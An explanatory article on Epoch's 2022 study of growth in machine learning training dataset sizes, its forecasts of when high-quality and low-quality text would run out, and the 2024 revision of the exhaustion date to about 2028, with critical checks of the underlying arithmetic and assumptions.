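# Epoch's 2022 study of training dataset sizes and its forecasts of when text data runs out

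## The 2022 study: how dataset size was measured and how fast it grew

*Trends in Training Dataset Sizes* is a study of how much data developers have used to train notable machine learning models. Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho published it in September 2022 for Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. They gathered figures for more than 200 models and fitted a growth rate for each field of application. Datasets for language models had grown by roughly 66% a year, and datasets for computer vision by roughly 23%. Within weeks, Epoch compared these rates with an estimate of how much text exists and projected that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 it revised that projection to a later date.

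A training dataset is the set of examples a model learns from, such as labelled photographs for an image classifier or books and web pages for a language model. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they fit the examples well. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An English token averages about 0.75 words, so a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. Since dataset sizes range from hundreds of words to trillions, Villalobos and Ho expressed growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A dataset that grows by 0.22 OOM a year becomes 10^0.22, or about 1.66, times as large each year.

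Developers want more data largely because they have more computing power. For language models built on the transformer, the dominant architecture, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives this rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

Compute means the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run. A developer with more compute can enlarge the model, add data or repeat the same data. Experiments on scaling suggest how to divide the compute among these uses. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the result as a rule that the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute requires about three times (√10) as much data.

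### What counts as a data point

There is no standard measure of dataset size, and Villalobos and Ho considered four. Uncompressed bytes overstate redundant material. A very high-resolution photograph has many times the pixels of an ordinary one, but probably not many times the information. Compressed bytes depend on the compression scheme. Measures from information theory come closest to what we want to know, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs the data), and alternatives such as mutual information are often hard to estimate.

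The remaining option was to count data points, using a natural unit for each domain. This has the opposite flaw from counting raw bytes, since a 16-by-16-pixel thumbnail and a detailed photograph each count as one image. Epoch's researchers accepted this flaw and defined dataset size as the number of unique data points a model sees during training. Developers often train on the same data several times, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* tells contributors to count each distinct data point once, regardless of the number of passes.

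The study measures dataset size in images for vision, words for language and speech, and timesteps for games. Sizes are therefore comparable only within a domain. Even comparing speech with text by word count is unreliable, because a spoken word carries more information than a written one.

A companion document, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, sets out the conversions. It measures text in words rather than tokens because the number of tokens depends on the software that splits the text. For English, it assumes 0.75 words per token and 200 million words per gigabyte. The 499 billion tokens in the dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3 therefore convert to 374 billion words, and the 40 gigabytes in GPT-2's dataset convert to 8 billion. Rotated or resized copies of an image do not count as new data because they take almost no effort to acquire. The document describes many of its conversion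 factors as guesstimates, intended only to give the right order of magnitude.

The document needs that tolerance because it measures translation data inconsistently and contains an arithmetic error. Its summary table counts translation data in words of the input language, but its worked examples count sentence pairs, which gives figures about a tenth as large. For an influential 2014 translation model, the document gives 36 million pairs, while a table that Epoch AI published later gives 350 million data points. The speech example should multiply 11,940 hours of audio by 13,680, the document's own figure for English words spoken per hour. It uses 820,800, which is sixty times too high, and gets 9.8 billion words instead of about 163 million.

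The mistake may have affected the results. The largest speech dataset in the study has 3 trillion words, or about 25,000 years of continuous speech at 13,680 words an hour. An error that inflated every speech entry sixtyfold would raise the dataset sizes without changing their growth rate, but an error in only some entries could change the growth rate too.

### The models in the sample

To enter the database, a model had to meet at least one of four conditions:

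- its paper had more than 1,000 citations;
- it advanced the state of the art;
- it had indisputable historical importance;
- its developers deployed it in an important context, such as a widely used search engine.

The collection began as the data for Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). Its compilers found models in literature reviews, histories of the field, highly cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals. It is therefore a sample of models that somebody considered notable, and is not meant to cover every model that researchers trained.

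### The growth rates

For each domain, Villalobos and Ho fitted an exponential trend, which is a straight line when the logarithm of dataset size is plotted against publication date. The slope is the growth rate in OOM a year, and dividing log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) by the slope gives the doubling time in years. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the slopes in this way.

| Domain | Systems | Smallest to largest dataset | Growth, OOM a year [95% interval] | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
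|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 79 | 100 to 2 trillion words | 0.22 [0.18; 0.28] | 1.66 | 16 months |
| Vision | 55 | 2,000 to 3 billion images | 0.09 [0.08; 0.11] | 1.23 | 40 months |
| Speech | 13 | 900 to 3 trillion words | 0.21 [0.17; 0.30] | 1.62 | 17 months |
| Games | 12 | 700,000 to 400 billion timesteps | 0.09 [0.08; 0.15] | 1.23 | 40 months |
| Recommendation | 11 | 100 million to 10 billion | 0.05 [0.00; 0.47] | 1.12 | 6 years |
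| Drawing | 10 | 60,000 to 4 billion | 0.43 [0.17; 0.64] | 2.69 | 8 months |

Only the top two rows can be relied on much. Epoch considered the samples in the other four domains too small for any meaningful conclusion. The interval for recommendation systems, for example, runs from no growth to nearly a tripling every year. Most of those systems competed for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, so they were trained on the same dataset within a few years of each other.

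The interval for language corresponds to yearly growth of between 51% and 91%. Villalobos and colleagues used these rates in their projection but stated them as doubling times of 15.8 months for language (interval 11.2 to 20.9) and 41.5 months for vision (interval 30.4 to 48.3). These are the same trends with slightly different rounding and slightly wider error bars.

### The history behind the two main trends

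In vision, the smooth exponential trend is mostly a simplification. Between 1998 and 2016, about a third of the models in the sample were trained on either MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs, so many points on the chart cluster at those two sizes. A few much larger datasets appeared from around 2016, the largest being JFT-3B, with 3 billion images. The chart has almost no points between one million and 100 million images, which Villalobos and Ho found puzzling and attributed to the small sample. They thought it was too early to say whether the largest datasets marked a new, faster trend.

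Language datasets grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1990 and 2022. Until 2014, some notable models still learned from very little text, such as the Deep Belief Network, which used under 200,000 words. After 2016, according to Epoch, virtually all notable language models used more than 100 million words. Epoch suggested that newer architectures such as the transformer, which can use far more data, might account for the change. The transformer could explain only the later years, because it dates from June 2017 and the apparent break in the data comes around 2014-2015.

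Speech and vision show a jump at about the same time. Training compute also accelerated around 2015, although Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* that growth in parameter counts picked up only in 2018. A simultaneous shift in data and compute would make sense, given the formula that links them. But these studies draw on overlapping collections of models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Villalobos and Ho also allowed that the break in dataset sizes might be an artefact of the small sample.

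FLAN, a Google model from 2021, has the largest dataset in the language chart, at 1.87 trillion words. Google researchers made FLAN by further tuning an existing model, LaMDA-PT, on tasks phrased as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports that LaMDA-PT was originally trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia text. Multiplying that by 0.75 gives 1.87 trillion, so Epoch's figure is the token count from LaMDA-PT's original training, converted to words.

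The instruction-tuning stage processed about 250 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each), one ten-thousandth as many as pretraining. The conversion is approximate because the pretraining text included computer code and about a tenth of it was not in English. Epoch AI's later table lists the related model LaMDA at 1.6 trillion, about 15% lower, which is close agreement for this kind of data.

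### Typical datasets and the largest ones

A trend line fitted to all notable models describes the dataset size of the typical notable model. Forecasting when developers will run out of data requires the size of the largest dataset in use, which may grow at a different rate.

In vision, the largest datasets grew much faster than the fitted trend. JFT-3B is more than 2,000 times the size of ImageNet, a difference of 3.4 OOM. At the fitted rate of 0.09 OOM a year, that increase would have taken 37 years. Developers reached that size within a few years of 2016, while most of the sample stayed near the old sizes, which lowered the fitted slope.

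For language, the growth rate of the largest datasets depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's later table allows a rough check using only the language models that set a new record for dataset size, ending with FLAN in September 2021. The record grew by about 0.34 OOM a year from a 2011 model with 850 million words, by about 0.21 from GloVe in January 2014 (42 billion words), which is almost exactly the fitted rate for all models, and by only 0.14 from Google's translation system of September 2016 (390 billion words). With so few records, each measured somewhat differently, the largest language dataset could have grown anywhere from 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold a year. The fitted rate of 1.66-fold is within that range, but the interval in the study's table, 0.18 to 0.28 OOM a year, is much too narrow for the largest datasets. Epoch AI's later estimate for language is 3.7-fold a year.

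The same team had this problem with model size. Villalobos and colleagues had 238 models, chosen by the same four criteria, and a single line through those published from 2018 to 2022 rose by 0.9 OOM a year. They then split the sample at a clear gap between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. Models below the gap grew by 0.5 OOM a year, while those above it showed no trend. Much of the single line's steepness therefore came from the arrival of a separate cluster of very large models. They reasonably warned that dividing a small sample into groups risks overfitting, but *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes* contains no comparable split for data, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.22 reflects steady growth and how much reflects a change in the makeup of the sample.

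### Which models get counted

The statement that virtually all notable language models after 2016 used more than 100 million words does not hold in a larger sample. In Epoch AI's later table, 20 language models from 2016 to 2020 have between 0.9 million and 2 million data points. Of the 68 language models from 2017 to 2020, 23 fall below 100 million and a dozen more are at that figure. A few of the 23 are translation or question-answering systems whose entries may not count words, but most are ordinary language models.

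Many of their names include WT2 or PTB, short for WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, two small collections of text that researchers use to compare methods. The comparison is fair only if everyone trains on the same text, so a team that wants the best score on WikiText-2 uses its 2 million words, even if it could get more text. Two models in the table are dated 26 September 2016. One is a research model trained on 930,000 words, and the other is Google's translation system, trained on about 400,000 times as many. Both figures correctly measure how much data a notable model used in 2016, but only Google's indicates how much data developers could use.

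Small models can qualify as notable under the ordinary rules. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* treats a model as state of the art if it leads on a recognised benchmark, and a benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations or ten submissions from three research groups. Some small models may also have been added another way, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) mentions that the full database includes models found during research on algorithmic progress. That database has grown to 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are flagged as notable, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. Small datasets had largely disappeared from the 2022 sample of 79 language systems, although researchers continued to use them.

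Twenty extra points near a million words, all at the recent end of the chart, would pull the end of the fitted line down and lower the estimated growth rate. The early end of the line is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes its coverage before 2010 as quite sparse and focused on models that textbooks mention, which may not be typical of their time. The 95% interval reflects the scatter among the models that Epoch collected. It doesn't account for papers that Epoch did not collect, or for the effect of adding a whole class of benchmark models.

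Errors in individual records are a smaller worry. Epoch AI now grades its entries by confidence. The best grade means a value is accurate to within a factor of three, and the worst means to within a factor of about 31. Random errors of that size add scatter to a trend spanning seven orders of magnitude but don't change its slope much.

The choice of which models to include affects the estimated growth rate more than the size of the largest dataset. Adding more models trained on WikiText-2 would not change the largest language dataset of 2022, which was the one used to train FLAN, at just under 2 trillion words. A projection needs both that starting size and a rate at which the largest dataset will grow. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the rate in two ways. They extended the trend through all notable models, and they separately calculated the best dataset size for the computing power they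 expected developers to have in each future year.

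## Late 2022: from growth rates to a date for running out of text

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended roughly this approach in 2020. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data.

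Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice left large models badly short of data. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best use of compute in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss (error in predicting the next token) at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

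L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. If D stops growing, no increase in model size can push the loss below E + B/D^β, which is why data can become a bottleneck.

All three analyses supported the square-root rule for dataset size, with exponents of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. The best model size grew at about the same rate, which kept the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, this gives D ≈ 1.83 × √C. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, D is 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times what Gopher had used. DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on that amount. It scored 67.6% on MMLU,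 a collection of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

Using the same rule, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, or about 16 trillion words. That is more than eight times the size of the largest dataset in Epoch's study.

The blogger nostalgebraist took up this problem in a 2022 post, "chinchilla's wild implications". According to Villalobos and colleagues, the post estimated the amount of high-quality text and predicted that compute-optimal models could grow to only 1.6 times Chinchilla's size before the text ran out. At 20 tokens per parameter, the limit is a 112-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.7 trillion words. FLAN's dataset was already that large. Epoch set out to estimate a date instead of a fixed limit, by modelling how fast both datasets and the supply of text were growing.

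The Chinchilla rule has held up fairly well since. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that DeepMind had fitted the formula badly because its optimizer stopped too early, but their corrected fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used. A newer analysis, *Skaling* (2026), estimates that the best ratio falls as compute grows, which would make data needs grow more slowly than the square root of compute. But it still estimates 20 to 40 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the scale at which Epoch expected high-quality text to run out. The disagreement matters more for forecasts that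 reach into the 2030s and beyond.

### Two projections of demand

Villalobos and colleagues published the first version of their paper in October 2022. Epoch rewrote it in 2024, so the current version contains different models and dates. The historical projection in the first version starts from the largest language and vision datasets at the time and extends the growth rates from the dataset study. Language datasets grow from about 2 trillion words by a factor of 1.69 a year (doubling every 15.8 months), and vision datasets grow from 3 billion images by a factor of 1.22 a year.

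The weakness of this method is that past growth in data depended on unusually fast growth in compute. The second projection therefore starts from Epoch AI's earlier forecast of compute for the largest training runs, which doubles about every six months at first. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so growth in the forecast gradually returns to the slower pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. The median forecast is 10^25.9 FLOP in 2025, 10^28.7 in 2030 and 10^32.4 in 2040.

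Villalobos and colleagues used the square-root rule to convert compute into dataset size. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year and the best dataset size doubles, which is faster than the historical trend. By the 2040s, the median compute path implies data growth of only about 1.4-fold a year, slower than the historical trend.

Both projections cap dataset size at the stock of data. Once the largest dataset equals the stock, it can grow only as fast as people produce new text.

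### How much text exists

Villalobos and colleagues built five models of the total stock, which the paper calls low-quality text, and combined them. The amounts below are in trillions of words, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Main assumptions | Stock in 2022, trillions of words | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Each person produces 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and devices record 0.5% to 50% of them | 146,000 [34,100; 428,000] | 5.2% |
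| Internet users | Each user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year | 2,010 [647; 6,280] | 8.1% |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs make up 5% to 40% of the internet's text | 441 [121; 1,460] | 8.1% |
| Indexed websites | Search engines index tens of billions of sites, with 500 to 50,000 words each | 221 [52; 6,530] | not estimated |
| Common Crawl | Half of each monthly copy of the web made by the nonprofit Common Crawl is new | 96 [45; 284] | 16.7% |
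| Combined | | 741 [69; 71,300] | 7.2% |

The growth rates come mostly from a simple model of how much people write online. The text added each year equals the world's population multiplied by the share of people who use the internet and the amount each user writes. The researchers took population from United Nations projections, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and assumed that output per user stays constant. They tested the shape of the model on monthly submissions to the discussion site Reddit, and it fitted them better than a plain exponential or S-shaped curve did. In the model, growth in the stock of text slows from 7% a year to about 1% by 2100 as the share of people online levels off.

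The combined interval spans a factor of a thousand, largely because the models measure different things. Anyone can download Common Crawl's text, but the recorded-speech model includes phone calls and private messages, which no developer could lawfully collect on that scale. Villalobos and colleagues said the high end came from the two models they trusted least. They suggested reading 100 trillion words as the amount available to one rich company such as Google, and 1,000 trillion as the amount available to all technology companies together. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, calls and meetings.

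The lowest of these three figures, about 50 times the size of FLAN's dataset, is the relevant one for a forecast about individual developers. At the historical growth rate, the largest dataset would reach that size around 2030, a couple of years before Epoch's median date for running out of low-quality text.

### The stock of high-quality text

Developers avoided training on unfiltered web text when they could, because models learned more from books, papers and similar sources. Epoch's researchers had no direct measure of quality. They observed that the preferred sources had all passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or upvotes on a link, so their working definition of high-quality text was text that had passed such a filter.

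To size this stock, they looked at the ingredients of three well-known training datasets: The Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the dataset for Google's PaLM. About half of each was web text, with 15-20% books, 10-20% scientific papers, and less than 10% each of code and news. They then estimated how much of three of these ingredients existed:

- **Books:** 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words, based partly on a count of 10 to 30 million digital books at 100,000 words each.
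- **Papers:** 0.6 to 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers averaging 6,000 words.
- **Code:** 0.32 to 4.2 trillion "words", from 21 to 65 terabytes of public repositories, of which about a quarter is source code and the rest is stored history.

Finally, they assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, and scaled up the total for those three to estimate the whole. For example, if the three total 3.6 trillion words and make up 40%, the whole dataset has 9 trillion. That was the median estimate, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Experts produce much of this text for a living, so the researchers assumed it would grow with the world economy, at 4-5% a year.

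The scaling-up step derives the quantity of good web text from the quantity of books, papers and code, rather than from a direct count. With the median figures, web text, the remaining 60%, comes to 5.4 trillion words, less than 6% of the estimate for Common Crawl alone. The forecast therefore assumed that developers would keep to the existing mix of sources and leave most of the web unused, which proved too restrictive.

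The geographical scope is also unclear. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary for Epoch's website, describes the stock as English-language text. But the models of speech and internet users include people worldwide, whatever language they use.

### The exhaustion dates

Comparing each projection of demand with each stock gives six exhaustion dates. The table shows medians and 90% intervals in decimal years, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

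| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.55; 2025.75] | 2024.1 [2023.2; 2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4; 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6; 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037; 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032; 2049.8] |

In the abstract, Epoch forecast that high-quality text would run out "likely before 2026", although the medians of both projections fall in 2024. The later date matches the upper ends of the 90% intervals, each of which leaves a 5% chance of a later date. The historical projection therefore gives a 95% chance of exhaustion by about October 2025, and the compute projection gives the same chance by about April 2025.

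Later writers have quoted both dates. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a paper on training repeatedly on the same text, cites the forecast as exhaustion by 2024, as did Epoch AI when it revised the date. In the Associated Press article *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text*, O'Brien (2024) described a 2026 cutoff. The whole distribution is a better basis for scoring the forecast than either date alone, because the choice between them changes the error by more than a year.

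### Checking the high-quality date by hand

The main result needs only four numbers. The high-quality stock was 9 trillion words and the largest dataset about 2 trillion, so the stock was 4.5 times as large. Demand was growing 1.69-fold a year and the stock about 1.04-fold. They meet after t years, when

2 × 1.69^t = 9 × 1.04^t

t = ln 4.5 / ln(1.69 / 1.04) ≈ 3.1 years

The paper refers to "the largest datasets used to date" but gives no starting date for the 3.1 years. Epoch probably counted from September 2021, when Google researchers published FLAN. That gives late 2024, close to the published median of 2024.5. Repeating the calculation from 2021 with the low and high estimates of the stock gives mid-2023 and early 2026, which roughly matches the published 90% interval. Counting from the paper's publication in October 2022 gives late 2025, which is later than the top of that interval.

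That would be a reasonable choice, since a record from 2021 should sit on the trend in 2021. But the projection then assumed that the largest dataset grew by about three quarters between FLAN and October 2022, when the paper still put the record at 2 trillion words. Starting from the observed record in October 2022 would have made the projected exhaustion date a year later.

The exhaustion date isn't very sensitive to the size of the stock, because demand grows exponentially. Doubling the stock to 18 trillion words would delay exhaustion by only about 17 months. The growth rate has a larger effect. The record-setting language models before 2022 are consistent with 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold growth a year, at which demand would reach the stock in two to five years. Counting from FLAN, that puts exhaustion between late 2023 and late 2026, even if the stock estimate is exactly right.

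The compute projection gives a similar date. Nine trillion words is about 12 trillion tokens, which is the compute-optimal amount for a 600-billion-parameter model. Training that model would take about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. On Epoch's median path, the largest training run would reach that level around the middle of 2024, about five months before it reached the 2025 figure. The agreement between the two projections gives some support to their estimates of demand, but it doesn't test the estimate of the stock, because both use the same 9 trillion words.

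### The later dates are harder to reproduce

The table's two dates for running out of low-quality text are eight years apart, at 2032.4 for the historical projection and 2040.5 for the compute projection. Slower growth in compute should eventually make the compute projection fall behind the historical one, but the published medians don't produce a gap this large. The same calculation with those medians gives about 2035 for the historical projection and 2034 for the compute projection. Epoch used full probability distributions, and its estimate of the stock is very wide, so results from the medians need not match the table exactly. But 2034 is just outside the compute projection's interval of 2034.6 to 2048.9, which suggests that Epoch's calculation used a slower path for compute than the published one.

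The image forecast has similar problems. Epoch estimated the stock from uploads to large social platforms and from an outside market report. The median, 4.4 trillion images, lies below its own 90% interval of 8.1 to 23 trillion, so at least one of these numbers must be a misprint. If the median is right, the stock was about 1,450 times the size of the largest image dataset. Growing 1.22-fold a year, the largest dataset would take 36 years to reach that size even if the stock stopped growing, which gives a date in the late 2050s rather than 2046. The researchers may have allowed for faster growth because a few very large image datasets appeared after 2016. They acknowledged spending less time on images than on text.

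### What Epoch concluded about a slowdown

In their November summary, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that all their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would make major gains in data efficiency, the performance a model gets from a given amount of data. They thought such gains were likely because unlabelled text had never been scarce, so researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently and easy improvements probably remained.

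The paper lists several other ways the forecast could fail. Compute might grow more slowly than expected. Models trained on text, images and video together might transfer knowledge between these types of data, which would effectively pool the separate stocks. Developers might find ways to automatically pick out good text from low-quality sources. Synthetic data could make the stock practically infinite, although the researchers were unsure how useful it would be or what it would cost. Governments or large companies could pay for more data, or collect it by recording people's screens.

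Villalobos and colleagues included errors in the scaling laws on this list, but they misreported the precedent. According to a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended five times as much data for ten times the compute, and DeepMind later reduced this to three times. Kaplan and colleagues had actually recommended 1.8 times as much data and a model about five times as large, so DeepMind's correction increased the need for data. The mistake doesn't affect the dates, because the calculations use the correct square-root rule, but readers could miss that a revised scaling law can bring exhaustion closer. Nearly everything else on the list would delay exhaustion, and the list omits the chance that the largest datasets would grow faster than the historical trend.

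The argument that running out of text would slow AI progress rests on the scaling laws. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that, according to these laws, about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years had come from training on more data. They gave no calculation for that share. If it is right, a developer that ran out of new text would lose a major source of improvement, but could still make progress through better algorithms and, for a while, larger models.

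The researchers wrote that progress "might" slow, and warned readers against concluding from the projections that a slowdown was inevitable. In the November summary, Epoch estimated a chance of about 20% that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. So Epoch thought it nearly certain that high-quality text would run out by 2026 if trends continued, but unlikely that this would hold back scaling much in the following 14 years. The 20% was the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some Epoch staff, and the summary doesn't give the number of people polled or the range of their answers.

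## June 2024: why the date moved to 2028

Epoch's staff doubted early on that a shortage of text would hold AI back. In April 2023, Epoch announced an online dashboard of AI trends on the EA Forum, a discussion site. A reader asked whether its prediction that text would run out by 2040 (the 2022 compute projection for low-quality text) allowed for text written by AI models. The reply said that the date covered only human text. It also described a "soft consensus at Epoch" that data would probably not be a big obstacle compared with compute, because the staff expected AI-generated text and better data efficiency to make up for any shortage. The reply added that this view rested more on intuition than on rigorous research. The view is consistent with the 2022 staff poll, which gave a 20% chance of a significant slowdown, and it did not change the projected dates.

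A year later Epoch was changing the dates too. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported that Stanford University's AI Index had just repeated the old forecast. But Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, already expected there to be enough public text for another five or six years. He said Epoch had become less sure that developers needed to train only on high-quality text.

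Villalobos and five colleagues released the rewritten paper on 6 June 2024. The conference version, *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), followed in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers dropped the image forecast and the separate dates for high-quality and low-quality text, and instead estimated when developers would fully use the stock of public text written by people. Their median estimate was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

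### How much public text there is

Villalobos and colleagues started from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They estimated the size of Google's index from the number of results Google reports for particular words. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, from common to rare, and took the median. The estimate depends on the accuracy of Google's counts, and Google's ordinary search page gives counts about half as large as those from the programming interface that Epoch used.

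Epoch used the page count to estimate the effective stock, which is the amount of public human text after removing low-quality text and adding the gain from training on the rest more than once.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |
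| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough for training | about 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repetition | about 3 times | 2 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The first three rows give about 440 trillion tokens. Epoch's 510 trillion is higher because it comes from a simulation with uncertain inputs, and the ranges for pages and bytes per token are both skewed towards values that imply more text. The 20% and the threefold gain are midpoints calculated from Epoch's ranges. Multiplying 510 trillion by 0.2 and then by 3 gives 306 trillion, close to the published figure.

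The increase since 2022 came mostly from changes in how much of the web Epoch considered usable and how many times it thought a developer could use that text. Its estimate of the size of Common Crawl barely changed, from 96 trillion words in 2022, or 128 trillion tokens at 0.75 words per token, to 130 trillion tokens in 2024. The 2024 paper assumes 0.8 words per token, which makes little difference.

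The researchers were unsure how fast the stock of text grows. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep adding pages. Links may break roughly as fast as new ones appear, or Google may be dropping the least useful pages. Epoch settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year, which matters little when demand more than doubles every year. As a check, the researchers modelled how much text internet users produce and got 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages behind logins. They treated this figure as an upper limit.

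### Filtered web text against curated collections

In 2022 Epoch assumed that a good dataset needed a large share of books, papers and code, so the supply of these limited how much web text counted. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested whether web text alone could make a good dataset. They cited Epoch's forecast as one reason for the work.

The RefinedWeb pipeline started from Common Crawl's raw pages. It blocked 4.6 million fraudulent or adult domains, extracted the main text of each page and discarded the non-English documents, which were about half the total. Simple rules then removed spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as navigation buttons. Finally, the pipeline removed near-identical documents and any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared elsewhere. In all, it removed nearly 90% of the original documents and kept 5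 trillion tokens. The team left out Wikipedia and other well-known sources of good text so that developers could combine RefinedWeb with them.

To compare datasets, the researchers trained models that differed only in their training text. They did this with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 27 billion tokens, and again with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens. They then averaged each model's scores on six tasks, such as completing sentences, which it attempted without being shown examples.

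| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile (curated) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| RefinedWeb, filtered but with duplicates | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| C4 (an older filtered web dataset) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Unfiltered web text did slightly worse than The Pile, but filtering and deduplication put it ahead. When Penedo and colleagues processed The Pile the same way, the smaller model's score rose to 55.2%, which closed most of the gap. So the result is better evidence for the value of careful processing than for the value of web text itself. It still undermined Epoch's assumption, because it meant that developers could do without most of the books and papers. In larger tests, models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models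 of similar size. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the team then trained its Falcon models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, 84% of them from the web.

Epoch combined this with a 2023 experiment by Marion and colleagues, who got the best results after discarding half of an already filtered web dataset, leaving about 10% of the original text. Epoch concluded that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

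That range may be too high for the stock Epoch applied it to. The 510 trillion tokens are a raw count, and different pages often contain the same text. About half the text that passed RefinedWeb's filters was duplicated. By Epoch's figures, Common Crawl has 130 trillion tokens and about 45% of its pages are in English. RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens are therefore about 9% of the English text, just below the bottom of the range. Google's index probably contains fewer duplicates than Common Crawl, but if the usable share were half what Epoch assumed, the projected exhaustion date would be about ten months earlier.

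### Training on the same text again

Most developers of large language models had trained on each piece of text once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues tested how much worse models perform when they are trained on repeated text instead of new text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

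To describe the falling value of repetition, they replaced the number of tokens in DeepMind's scaling formula with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, which they estimated from their experiments to be about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are then worth 3.7 times the unique text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times. The total can never exceed 16 times the unique text, however long training continues.

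Epoch put the maximum gain from repeating data at between 3 and 15 times, then cut the top of the range to 5 because developers typically made only one to four passes. That limit is cautious by the formula, which gives a fivefold gain after fewer than six passes. Model size is the larger uncertainty. A compute-optimal model that used the full effective stock would have 15 trillion to 20 trillion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the largest model in the experiments. Penedo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models above 100 billion parameters may perform worse after even a few repeats, although that work repeated small parts of a dataset many times rather than the whole dataset. The formula also understated the loss of models trained for 44 passes, some of which got worse partway through training.

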